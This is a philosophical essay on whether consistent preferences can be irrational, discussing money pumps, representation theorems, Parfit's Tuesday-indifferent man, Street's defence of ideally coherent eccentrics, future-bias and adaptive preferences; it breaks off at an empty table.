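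Hume's argument is also difficult to apply to preferences as most decision theorists understand them. They take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, and judgements can be false. A Humean has to reply that "more desirable" means more desirable by the agent's own standards, so there is no further fact that could make the judgement false. Someone who thinks that the survival of the world is more desirable than an unscratched finger, whatever anybody wants, will reject this reply, and Hume's argument gives them no independent reason to accept it.

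### Three claims about what rationality permits

People who say that there is no arguing about tastes may have any of three claims in mind:

- No single preference is irrational by itself.
- Rationality permits any preferences that are consistent with one another and rest on no false belief. This is the *moderate Humean view*.
- Rationality permits any pattern of preferences at all. This is the *extreme Humean view*.

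The extreme view implies the moderate one. The moderate view implies that no preference is irrational by itself, since any preference belongs to some consistent ranking. Neither implication holds in reverse. A critic could accept that no preference is irrational by itself and still object to certain consistent combinations, such as the preferences of Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't mind future pain if it will fall on a Tuesday.

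Russell and Norvig write that a utility function can account for "any set of preferences". If we take this literally, it is false. Only 13 of the 27 possible patterns over three flavours are complete and transitive, and no utility function represents the other 14. With four flavours there are six pairs, and so 3⁶ = 729 patterns. Of these, 24 are strict orders, 36 have one tied pair and no other ties, 14 divide the flavours into just two levels, and one ranks all four equally. That makes 75. The proportion shrinks quickly as we add more outcomes:

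| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible patterns | Consistent rankings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| 4 | 6 | 729 | 75 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 59,049 | 541 | 0.9% |

A single preference can't be inconsistent, because it compares only two outcomes and every pattern of preferences over two outcomes is consistent. With five outcomes, fewer than one pattern in a hundred is. So the textbook's sentence has to mean any *consistent* set of preferences, and it expresses the moderate view of rationality.

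*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) traces the moderate view to Hume's passage about the scratched finger. But Hume says nothing there about consistency. He allows two exceptions in which a passion can be called unreasonable, and both involve false judgements. If passions represent nothing, three passions that form a cycle can't contradict the truth any more than a single passion can. His argument therefore seems to support the extreme view at least as well as the moderate one. Moderate Humeans need a separate argument for consistency, and they must also answer John Broome's objection that their view becomes the extreme one if people may redescribe outcomes as they please.

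### Money pumps

The best-known argument for consistency is that people with cyclic preferences can end up paying for something they could have had for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a story set in 1955, adapted from the first published example. A dean has three contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
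| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers contract A to B, and B to C, because in each case she gets more prestige for only a little less money. But she prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C. She pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

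Cyclic preferences needn't be silly. Gustafsson also imagines someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar for her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, and she has a sensible reason for each preference.

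The dean's scheme works only if the candidate fails to look ahead. Suppose he charges her only for the last exchange, a refusal ends the trading, and she knows this in advance. She can see that if she accepts B, she will then pay to get A back. Accepting B therefore means ending up with A and $20 less, and she would rather have C than that. So she exchanges A for C, refuses B, and keeps C without paying anything.

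Gustafsson's solution, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, is to ask for the money first. The dean tells the candidate that she can pay $20 now and keep A for good. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C, and if she refuses all three offers she will keep A for free. She reasons backwards from the end:

- If he offers her C, she will take it, because she prefers C to A.
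- So if she refuses B, she will end up with C. She prefers B to C, so she will take B.
- So if she refuses to pay now, she will end up with B. She prefers A to B even when A costs her $20, so she pays.

She has paid for a contract that she could have kept by saying no three times. She wasn't deceived, and she predicted every step correctly. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson can make such a person pay more than $1,000,000, if her preferences remain cyclic when we add the same small sum to every option.

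An earlier repair repeated each offer that the agent rejected. Ken Binmore had worried that this sort of reasoning requires her to trust that she will choose rationally even after she has done something irrational. When the dean asks for the money first, each choice that is rational by this reasoning ends the trading. The agent never has to predict what she would do after an irrational choice, so the argument can assume less about her.

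The argument still assumes that she prefers A to B by some margin, so that there is a price she would pay, and that her preferences stay the same throughout. Some critics object that people can revise their preferences when they see trouble coming, but as Gustafsson replies, if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape the dean, the argument has succeeded. It also assumes that she regards "A with $20 less" as the same outcome whether or not she could have had A for free. Whether that is so depends on how finely we may distinguish outcomes.

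Finally, she must choose at each step by looking only at the options still open to her. Arif Ahmed suggests instead that she avoid any option that could lead to a result she wouldn't have chosen from the full menu at the start. She would never choose A with $20 less from a menu that included A, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that, given her preferences, the backward reasoning shows that refusing is irrational. Ahmed can answer that she has still kept her money. That is a serious problem if the argument is supposed to show that cyclic preferences always cost money, but less of one if it is supposed to show that they leave her without a plan she can carry out by simply following her preferences.

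Only two of the 14 inconsistent patterns over three flavours are cycles of strict preferences, and the other 12 involve ties. Suppose someone is indifferent between jalapeño bubble-gum and pistachio, and between pistachio and vanilla, but would pay a dollar to get jalapeño instead of vanilla. An exploiter can give her 10 cents to swap jalapeño for pistachio and another 10 cents to swap pistachio for vanilla, then charge her 50 cents to get the jalapeño back. She loses 30 cents each time round, as long as a small bonus breaks a tie and she doesn't look ahead. Gustafsson gives a separate argument for transitivity that covers patterns like this, and similar arguments for completeness and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump, so even people who accept his method may disagree about how much "consistent" should include.

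None of these arguments is an objection to what a person prefers. The dean's scheme would work equally well whatever A, B and C were, and it would fail against anyone with a transitive ranking, however horrible. Gustafsson remarks that there is nothing irrational even about freely losing money if you don't prefer having more of it. The candidate's mistake is that she ends up with something worse by her own preferences.

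That makes the argument appealing to Humeans, though it goes further than Hume did. His exceptions cover people who misjudge the facts, and the candidate who pays the dean in advance hasn't misjudged any. If she is irrational, a preference can be open to criticism even when it involves no false belief.

### What the theorems leave open

The money pump supports the demand for consistency, but it doesn't show that rationality requires nothing more, which is what the first premise of the argument about tastes needs. The representation theorems don't show this either. They prove that anyone with consistent preferences can be described as maximising expected utility, but being describable in this way doesn't make someone rational.

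Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explain why. They argue against using the theorems to show that we ought to maximise expected utility and have beliefs that obey the laws of probability, but their objections also apply here. They point out that we could describe a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that wouldn't make it one. Or suppose a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. The theorem will assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his state of mind.

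Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem doesn't support even the weaker claim that we ought to behave *as if* we were maximising expected utility. That claim amounts to saying that our preferences ought to meet the theorem's conditions, which we had to assume at the outset. A theorem that assumes consistency can't show that rationality requires consistency, let alone that it requires nothing else. Similarly, every grammatical sentence can be drawn as a tree diagram, but that is no evidence that every grammatical sentence makes sense.

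They would prefer to defend principles of rationality as we defend principles in ethics, by weighing their advantages and drawbacks and comparing them with our considered judgements about particular cases. This seems sensible, but it removes a protection that Humeans might have hoped for. If judgements about cases count as evidence, so does the judgement that it would be crazy to let the world perish for the sake of a finger. Humeans may be able to explain that judgement away, as Hume tried to, but they can't dismiss it just because the preference is consistent.

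Another of their examples challenges the second premise. Jones has a glass of aged single malt in front of him. Given his beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility for him, yet he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences are consistent with each other, since a puritan might have exactly the same ones. If desires exist independently of preferences, as realists about utility think, then Jones's preference looks irrational even though it doesn't conflict with any of his other preferences.

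A Humean can accept this verdict. Jones's preference is faulty because it doesn't serve his own desires, and we can say so without claiming that whisky is worth drinking. But the Humean must then require preferences to be consistent with the agent's desires as well as with one another, and must apply the argument about tastes to desires. Constructivists don't face this problem, because on their view Jones has no desires of the relevant kind beyond what his preferences show.

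Decision theorists often claim less for their theory than the first premise does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves open which desires are appropriate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a woman whose abusive partner has manipulated her into wanting to please him. Her actions may fit her desires, and her utility function will represent how strong those desires are, but we can still think she ought to have different ones.

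Humeans can fairly ask their critics which consistent preferences are irrational and why. Mamou notes that anti-Humeans have no agreed answer, since different theories rule out different preferences. This is embarrassing for the critics, but it doesn't settle the question, because people also disagree about which beliefs are unreasonable, and few of us conclude that every consistent set of beliefs is reasonable.

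### Whether ice cream is too easy a case

The ice cream example makes the permissive view seem obviously right, but perhaps for the wrong reason. We naturally assume that Rosa enjoys jalapeño bubble-gum. If she does, she has the same excellent reason to order it that other people have to order chocolate chip. Her preference for an ice cream she enjoys is ordinary, even though the flavour is unusual.

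To test the permissive view, we have to take the enjoyment away. Suppose Rosa finds jalapeño bubble-gum no more pleasant than chocolate chip. She isn't curious about it, it reminds her of nothing, and she doesn't want to impress or annoy anyone. She just prefers to have eaten it. Her preference is as consistent as before, so on the moderate Humean view she is as rational as before. But it is much less obvious that we should agree. If we hesitate now but didn't earlier, her enjoyment persuaded us much more than her consistency did.

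Decision theorists can't simply restore enjoyment to the theory, because their predecessors deliberately removed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how John Hicks and Roy Allen, building on Vilfredo Pareto's work, argued in 1934 for excluding cardinal utility to rid economics of the psychology of pleasure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought cardinal utility back in 1944, but they derived it from preferences, not from pleasure. Such a theory treats Rosa's preference the same whether or not she enjoys the ice cream.

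Humeans can reply that enjoyment gives Rosa a reason only because she wants to enjoy herself. If she had no interest in pleasure, the fact that she would enjoy a cone would give her no reason to order it. Their opponents think the enjoyment gives her a reason whether or not she wants to enjoy herself. Both sides agree that the ordinary Rosa is rational, so we need a different example to decide between them.

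Later in their book, in a chapter on simple decisions, Russell and Norvig give an example of an odd preference that doesn't involve a pleasant taste. They imagine an agent that prefers to have a prime number of dollars in its bank account, so if it had $16 it would give away $3. They call this unusual but say that we can't call it irrational.

Suppose an agent ranks every prime bank balance above every other balance, and otherwise prefers more money to less. Its preferences are consistent, because a utility function can represent them. If n is the number of dollars in the account, let u(n) = n when n is prime and u(n) = −1/(n + 1) when it isn't. Every prime balance then has a positive utility and every other balance a negative one, and within each group more money has a higher utility.

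A money pump won't work on the agent either. When it goes from $16 to $13, it gives up $3 for a balance it prefers, and then stops. If a trickster keeps paying money into the account in the hope of getting back more than he put in, the agent will give away only enough to reach the nearest prime below its new balance. Since 13 is prime, its balance will never fall below $13 again, whatever he pays in.

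If this agent is irrational, it is because of what it wants. The oddness lies in the whole pattern more than in any one preference. A preference for $13 over $16 might express a dislike of even numbers, or of having too much money. We begin to wonder what the agent sees in primes only when we learn that it also prefers $17 to $18, and $13 to $15. So the claim that no single preference is irrational isn't enough to defend the agent, and Russell and Norvig need the moderate Humean view.

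Suppose a mathematician has these preferences because she smiles whenever she checks her balance and finds that it is prime. Her choice is no longer puzzling, since $3 seems a reasonable price for a smile, but she is now spending money on pleasure, just as the ice cream eater does. If she never looks at her balance and takes no pleasure in its being prime, the only justification she can offer for giving away the $3 is that she prefers to. Humeans think that this is enough. A critic will say that it merely repeats the preference we wanted her to justify. The textbook's verdict assumes that the Humeans are right, and nothing in the mathematics of utility supports that assumption.

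### What Stigler and Becker argued

People who defend the permissive view sometimes cite *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), in which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argue that tastes hardly differ. The paper is easily mistaken for a defense of everyone's right to their own tastes because its title is a Latin proverb meaning that there is no disputing about them.

On the usual reading of the proverb, tastes vary from person to person and nobody can argue anyone out of them, so an economist who traces some behaviour to a difference in tastes has to leave any further explanation to psychologists. On Stigler and Becker's reading, we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are "the same to all men". They want economists to assume that tastes are stable and alike, and to explain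 differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes.

To make this plausible, Stigler and Becker include some unusual prices. People who have listened to a lot of good music get more out of each further hour of it, so they listen more as time goes on. Stigler and Becker say that these listeners' taste for musical appreciation was the same all along, though we might say that they have acquired it. Experience has lowered the price of appreciation by reducing the time they need to get the same amount. Stigler and Becker would presumably ask whether years of eating chillies had made it easier for Rosa to get from a jalapeño cone what everyone wants from ice cream, instead of crediting her with a peculiar love of jalapeños.

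Stigler and Becker are giving advice about how to explain behaviour, not about which tastes are rational. They distrust explanations that appeal to differences in taste because an economist can invent a new taste to explain any behaviour. They could be right about this even if some tastes were irrational. If everybody wanted a prime number of dollars, tastes would be as stable and alike as their approach requires, but we could still ask whether it made sense to give away $3 to get from $16 to $13.

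## Preferences that seem irrational although they are consistent

Critics of the moderate Humean view have mostly argued from examples of imaginary people who know the facts and have consistent preferences, but seem to want senseless or terrible things. The examples support different points, and one of the most famous comes from a philosopher who drew a permissive conclusion from it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls thinks we would first look for an explanation. Perhaps the man is neurotic, or came to dread other people early in life and counts grass to avoid them. If no such explanation holds up, Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for this man. The man enjoys counting, so he has the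 same excuse as someone who enjoys jalapeño bubble-gum ice cream, though critics of the permissive view often cite the case as if its absurdity were obvious.

Elizabeth Anscombe considers a desire without enjoyment in *Intention* (1957). In her example, you tell someone that you want a saucer of mud. They will probably ask what for. If you say that it isn't for anything, they will try to find out what you see in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or you would like to have something of your own. If you reject every suggestion and insist that you just want it, Anscombe thinks they will no longer understand what you mean by "want". She doubts that you have described a desire at all, which is a more basic objection than calling the desire irrational.

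A decision theorist might answer that you have a preference for mud if you are disposed to choose it over other things. Warren Quinn challenges this kind of answer in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news. On the decision theorist's view, he prefers radios to be on, and a utility function could represent this preference by counting the radios that are on. But Quinn denies that this disposition gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. It explains his movements much as a reflex would, and he thinks a desire can justify an action only if the agent sees something good in what he wants.

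In a 1999 essay on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard describes a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. His values are perfectly coherent, he knows exactly what he is doing, and his motive is easy to understand because he enjoys cruelty. Korsgaard had argued that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in other people as well as in themselves. Gibbard's example suggests that consistency alone does not commit a person to valuing humanity in others.

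### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the example that philosophers have discussed most. A man cares equally about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds his pain as much as anyone would.

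At any one time, his preferences are consistent. Suppose today is Monday, and let the utility of each future be minus the total pain it contains on days other than Tuesday. Ten units of pain on Tuesday then have a utility of 0, and one unit on Wednesday has a utility of −1, so he prefers the ten. This assumes that agony on a Tuesday and agony on a Wednesday may count as different outcomes. Broome would allow that only if the difference gave the man a reason to prefer one to the other.

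He is easier to exploit over time. Suppose he has booked the milder operation for Wednesday. On Monday he will pay the clinic $20 to replace it with the Tuesday operation. Just after midnight he begins to care about Tuesday's pain, and he will pay another $20 to change back. He then has his original booking and $40 less. But anyone whose preferences change can lose money this way, including someone who buys a concert ticket and then stops liking the band, so the loss doesn't explain why his preference already seems irrational on Monday.

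Parfit's explanation is simpler. The man prefers agony to mild pain only because the agony will be on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it.

### Arbitrary lines

Parfit expects some readers to object that the case is too bizarre to judge, so he compares it with attitudes that many people share. Most of us care less about pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines a man with a cruder version of this bias, who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain starting thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain starting eleven months from now, because the three weeks count for only one and a half. Two months later, both periods of pain would be less than a year away, and he would wish he had chosen the shorter one.

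Another of Parfit's characters cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously to flood victims within the mile but won't help those a mile and a quarter away. He refuses because he cares less about their suffering, not because he has adopted a policy to limit his giving.

Parfit thinks it is perhaps defensible to care less about a pain because it is more distant, since concern then varies with distance. But it is hard to believe that a pain should matter half as much because it will come after 53 weeks instead of 52. In each of these cases, a person's concern depends on a purely positional property, such as a date or a distance, and changes abruptly at an arbitrary line.

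Humeans could accept a ban on arbitrary distinctions because, as Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics*, it rules out only combinations of desires. We can add it to the consistency conditions without admitting that any desire is irrational by itself. But the Tuesday man could then satisfy the ban by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, which Chappell thinks would only make his error worse. The altruist could likewise satisfy it by caring about nobody, which Parfit calls deplorable but perhaps not irrational. If we think the Tuesday man should instead start caring about agony on Tuesdays, we must believe that agony is worth avoiding.

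### Reasons from what we want

Parfit does believe this, because he thinks our reasons usually come from the objects of our desires. If you help someone, your reason is normally that she needs help, and if you read a book, your reason may be that it is witty. Your reason isn't simply that you want to help or to read. This suggests that a desire could be irrational by itself, if its object were in no way worth desiring or were even worth avoiding. Parfit imagines someone who wants to suffer great pain in the future, knowing that he will hate it and that it will bring him no benefit. Most of us would call this desire irrational, although the man draws no arbitrary line.

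Parfit applies this test generously. He borrows from Thomas Nagel the example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and calls this "an excellent whim". He has also heard of couples who leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy because they want their lives to end at the best point, before the ecstasy decays. Parfit says this desire is unusual but not clearly irrational, whereas wanting to die in order to end the ecstasy would be hard to understand.

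Parfit exempts tastes from rational criticism. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't bear the squeak of chalk although they don't mind very similar noises. If someone wants to eat something because they like its taste, Parfit says that the desire can't be irrational, even if the food disgusts everyone else. He therefore agrees with Russell and Norvig about the ice cream, but he appeals to the pleasure of eating it rather than to the freedom to prefer anything. In his view, rational criticism applies mainly to our preferences *between* pleasures and pains. Rosa would be open to such criticism if she enjoyed jalapeño bubble-gum equally every day but cared less about enjoying it on a Tuesday.

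An irrational desire can still give someone a reason indirectly. A person with claustrophobia may know that a lift is safe and still desperately want to get out. Parfit thinks this desire may be irrational, but that she has a good reason to leave because she intensely dislikes being there. Quinn's man would have a similar reason if silent radios made him miserable.

It is less clear what Parfit should say about Russell and Norvig's agent that wants a prime number of dollars. Being prime is not a positional property, so the agent doesn't draw the kind of line that Parfit objects to. Under Parfit's test, we then have to ask whether a prime balance is in any respect worth desiring. If the agent gives away $3 because it likes the idea of having $13, its preference may be a whim like the parsley. If it doesn't even like the idea, its preference looks more like wanting a saucer of mud. People who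 disagree about which objects are worth desiring can't use this test to settle their disagreement.

Humeans have a more principled reason to resist. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, traces the appeal of their view to the link between reasons and motivation. Reasons are supposed to be able to motivate people, and desires do motivate them. If the reason to avoid agony doesn't depend on anything the Tuesday man cares about, it is unclear how it could motivate him. Opponents can reply that it would motivate him if he were rational, but Hubin notes that defenders of any theory of reasons can say the same about the reasons they favour.

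Reasons from objects may also make too many preferences count as irrational. One might argue that the timing of a pain doesn't matter because pain feels equally bad whenever it comes. Chappell explains that Parfit uses the same argument against people who think rationality requires self-interest, since pain also feels equally bad whoever has it. Yet Parfit doesn't think it irrational to care more about one's own community. Anyone who shares both of his judgements has to explain why "she is my neighbour" can be a reason for greater concern when "it is not a Tuesday" can't.

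### Whether future agony matters to someone who doesn't care

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turned these thoughts into what he called the Agony Argument against *subjectivism*, the view that all our reasons depend on our desires. He argued that we all have a reason now to avoid future agony, and that subjectivists can't account for this because someone might not care now about future agony. He concluded that subjectivism is false.

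Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts that we all have a reason to avoid future agony but thinks subjectivists can account for it. When the agony comes, you will want it to stop, so you will have a reason to avoid it. Sobel adds a principle of rationality that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. The Tuesday man, as Parfit describes him, therefore has a reason now to avoid agony on Tuesday, because when Tuesday comes he will want very much to be out of pain.

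Shemmer (2019) objects in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. Sobel says that we serve our own concerns by following it, but this assumes that our future concerns already count. The principle also has odd consequences. Suppose you know that you will eventually lose all your intellectual interests and devote your life to making money. You don't disapprove of such a life, but it doesn't attract you. On Sobel's principle, you have a reason to start helping your future self get rich.

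Shemmer's view lies between the two sides. In his example, a careless young mountaineer jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair cursing his younger self, but he says he doesn't care. Shemmer argues that we often misjudge what we care about, so we can have good reason to adopt stable policies towards our future. Our future reasons sometimes count now because of these policies, though how much they count varies from person to person. This fits the fact that we don't always consider careless people irrational, but it gives up Parfit's claim that *everyone* has a reason to avoid future agony.

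Chappell thinks that Sobel's principle leaves a deeper problem unsolved. Even if it gives everyone a reason to *act* to avoid agony, it doesn't give anyone a reason to *want* to avoid it. For a subjectivist, desires to be in agony, to avoid agony and to count blades of grass like a robot all give reasons in the same way, by being desires. Chappell finds this hard to believe, because what agony is like seems to warrant the desire to avoid it.

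### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street rejects the premise that Sobel accepts. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she holds that what people have reason to do depends in the end on what they themselves value. She calls characters like the Tuesday man, the grass counter and Caligula "ideally coherent eccentrics". She thinks that if such people existed and were fully coherent, they would have reason to act on their values. She tries to make this easier to believe by asking readers to imagine these people in detail.

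*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by Chappell, describes two ways Street fills in the Tuesday man's life. In the first, he is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays. At midnight on Monday his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for Tuesday. His earlier selves must plot to make him go through with it, and his Tuesday self will try to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. The man on Monday may then trouble us because he is imposing agony on someone who objects to it, which looks like a moral fault.

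On the second reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street calls this character Indy and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history gave his species a regular psychological cycle. During one part of the cycle, which happens to coincide with Tuesdays, Indy is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. He knows when he makes his plans that the pain won't distress him. His choice no longer seems irrational, or even very strange, since we would probably book our operations for Tuesdays too if we were like him.

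Chappell replies that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If we locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. So his preferences may reflect a real difference in his experiences. Chappell proposes a third reading, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preference is about Tuesdays as such. If he wrongly believed that today was Wednesday, his pain would feel as agonizing as it does on any other day.

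To separate this man from Indy, Chappell offers them a choice. Either a machine gives them the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by first convincing them that it is Wednesday, or they suffer moderately on Wednesday. Someone who is indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and had been lucky enough not to have any. If he chooses the intense suffering, we can no longer defend him by saying that Tuesdays don't distress him.

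This is a good reply to the suggestion that the Tuesday man only seems irrational because we have imagined him badly. Once Chappell specifies the details, the preference seems as irrational as before. But Street's view doesn't depend on finding a sympathetic version of every eccentric. She can say that the man's choice horrifies us because *we* care about agony, and that our horror doesn't show he has made a mistake. She can say the same about Caligula, and add that the rest of us have every reason to stop him. Chappell's thought experiment makes her view harder to accept but doesn't refute it.

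### Preferring pain to be over

Nobody is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but many people have a preference that depends just as much on when pain happens. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips 2021) quotes Parfit's example. You wake up in hospital and can't remember whether you have had your operation. The surgeons can't use anaesthetics, and afterwards they give patients a drug to make them forget the operation. The nurse knows that you either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people hope they had the ten-hour operation, although their lives would then contain nine more hours of agony.

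Philosophers call this *future-bias*. It differs from *near-bias*, which is caring more about the near future than the distant future, and the two can conflict. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit recalls deciding over his tenth birthday cake that he would always eat the marzipan last. Near-bias favours eating it first, but future-bias favours saving it so that the best part is still to come.

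Parfit's objection to indifference about pain on future Tuesdays seems to apply to future-bias too, since yesterday's operation hurt no less for being in the past. Most philosophers regard near-bias as irrational because a difference in time alone doesn't affect how good or bad an experience is. But Phillips explains that the same argument would condemn future-bias, which most of us find reasonable. Our inability to change the past doesn't justify the bias, because if you knew for certain that someone would torture you this afternoon, you couldn't change that either, but you would still mind it more than torture that was over.

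The philosopher David Brink accepts that future-bias is irrational, and points out that it makes our preferences unstable. While both operations lie ahead, you prefer the shorter one, but once the longer one is over, you wish you'd had it instead. He also finds it suspicious that we seem to have the bias about pleasures and pains but not about disgrace, for example, or about the pains of people far away. *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* reports a more complicated pattern, in which whether people are future-biased about an event depends partly on whether it is good or bad, whether it happens to them or to someone else, and whether it involves pleasure or pain.

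Dougherty (2015) argues in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* that future-bias also distorts ordinary decisions. He imagines Victoria, who gives past pleasures and pains a fifth of the weight of future ones. (Her bias is milder than most people's. Ten hours of past pain count as two hours of future pain for her, so in Parfit's hospital she would hope for the one-hour operation.) On Friday she has to decide whether to spend an hour of Saturday mowing the lawn or sunbathing. A tidy lawn has a value of 15 to her, an hour of mowing has a value of −10, and an hour of sunbathing has a value of 10.

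| | On Friday | When the hour is over |
|---|---|---|
| Mow the lawn | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Sunbathe | 10 | 2 |

Victoria chooses to sunbathe and then regrets it, although she has learned nothing new about the lawn or the sun.

On Sunday she clears rubbish from a riverbank, which she finds unpleasant. The night before, she decided that five painful hours would be a fair contribution. But once she has worked them, they are in the past and seem to her like only one. If she concludes that she still owes four, she will work nine hours in all, which will then seem like 1.8. If she keeps reasoning this way, she will end up working almost 25 hours.

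Future-bias is only partly to blame in the riverbank example. Victoria could decide that a fair contribution is whatever seemed fair in advance, and go home after five hours. She would still be future-biased, since she would be relieved that the five hours were over. Dougherty recognizes that many people are more confident that future-bias is reasonable than they are in the premises of any argument against it. He hopes that several such arguments together will reduce that confidence.

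Lowry and Peterson (2011) argue instead, in *Pure Time Preference*, that even if an event's place in time is no reason to prefer it, time may be a neutral ground on which people are free to base a preference. This would explain why future-bias can be permissible without being required. But a defender of the Tuesday man will want to say the same about Tuesdays, and Parfit would need to show that they are not neutral in this way.

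Phillips thinks that future-biased preferences can't be rational or irrational, and that everyone in this debate has wrongly assumed they can. On her view, we can assess a preference only if the person could, in principle, imagine both alternatives well enough to see what would make one preferable. A preference between sitting on a round square and standing on a round triangle fails this condition. If the alternatives are pleasures or pains, she thinks the person must be able to imagine the experiences from the inside.

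Future-bias would then be hard to defend. Ten hours of surgery feel the same whether they happened yesterday or will happen tomorrow, so imagining the pain doesn't reveal that it is over, which is the feature the preference depends on. If Phillips is right, we can call near-bias irrational without explaining why future-bias is not. But her condition is demanding, because we normally think we understand the difference between having had an operation and waiting for one, even if we can't picture it.

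### Preferences with a faulty history

Some philosophers have looked for a position between the Humeans and Parfit. They criticize how people came to have their preferences, but not the preferences themselves.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes a test that he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which you repeatedly bring all the relevant information to mind, as vividly as you can and at suitable moments. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If he kept reminding himself how few dogs bite, his aversion might fade, in which case it was irrational. Brandt designed the test to be free of value judgements, so applying it doesn't require anyone to decide whether dogs are worth liking.

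Parfit's *Deliberative Theory* is a general version of this idea. On this theory, we have most reason to do what would best achieve what we would want if we knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Parfit objects that a man who met these conditions might still prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. If he owned a doomsday machine, the theory would imply that using it was rational.

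A defender might reply that nobody thinking clearly could have such a preference. Parfit asks whether this is a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, the defender must already have decided which desires are irrational and built that decision into the meaning of "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction, it may well be false. Parfit thinks that even if it is true, a complete theory of rationality should settle whether such a preference would be irrational.

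Vivid information can also change desires that had nothing wrong with them. Gibbard remarks in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that dwelling on what goes on inside people's bodies might put him off dining in company, but this wouldn't show that it was irrational to enjoy it. A prejudice that someone acquired early enough might also pass Brandt's test, only because it is too entrenched for any amount of reflection to remove.

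Jon Elster criticizes a different kind of history in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In one version, the fox's new belief is false, and a Humean can criticize him for that. Elster is more interested in cases where the desire itself changes. The fox might know that the grapes are sweet but stop wanting sweet things because wanting what he can't have is painful.

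Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*. It happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to become content with less. It also differs from learning because it tends to reverse when circumstances change. Someone who gave up on city life because she couldn't afford it may want it again once she can, but someone who tried the city and disliked it probably won't.

Elster was mainly concerned with the use of preferences to judge how well a society is doing. If people who can't get an education stop wanting one, the loss won't show up in their preferences. This is a good reason not to treat satisfied preferences as a measure of welfare, but it doesn't obviously make the people irrational. Their preferences may be consistent and well informed, and they have good reason not to torment themselves over what they can't have. We also learn little about the object of a preference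 from how the preference arose. The fox might have lost his taste for grapes because of a conditioned reflex and still be right that he is better off eating something else.

### Four complaints

In arguments about all these cases, people use "irrational" to make four complaints that are easy to confuse:

- *Inconsistent*: the person's preferences don't fit together.
- *Ill-informed*: the preference rests on a false belief or would not survive better information.
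- *Unsupported by reasons*: nothing about the object makes it worth preferring.
- *Morally bad*: the preference shows too little concern for others, or a wish to harm them.

An example from Parfit (2001) shows why we should separate the complaints about information from those about reasons. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to jump. Once you know the facts, what it is rational for you to do can no longer differ in this way from what you have reason to do. This is why the characters in the hardest cases are stipulated to know everything relevant.

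| Case | Complaint it best supports | What would answer the complaint |
|---|---|---|
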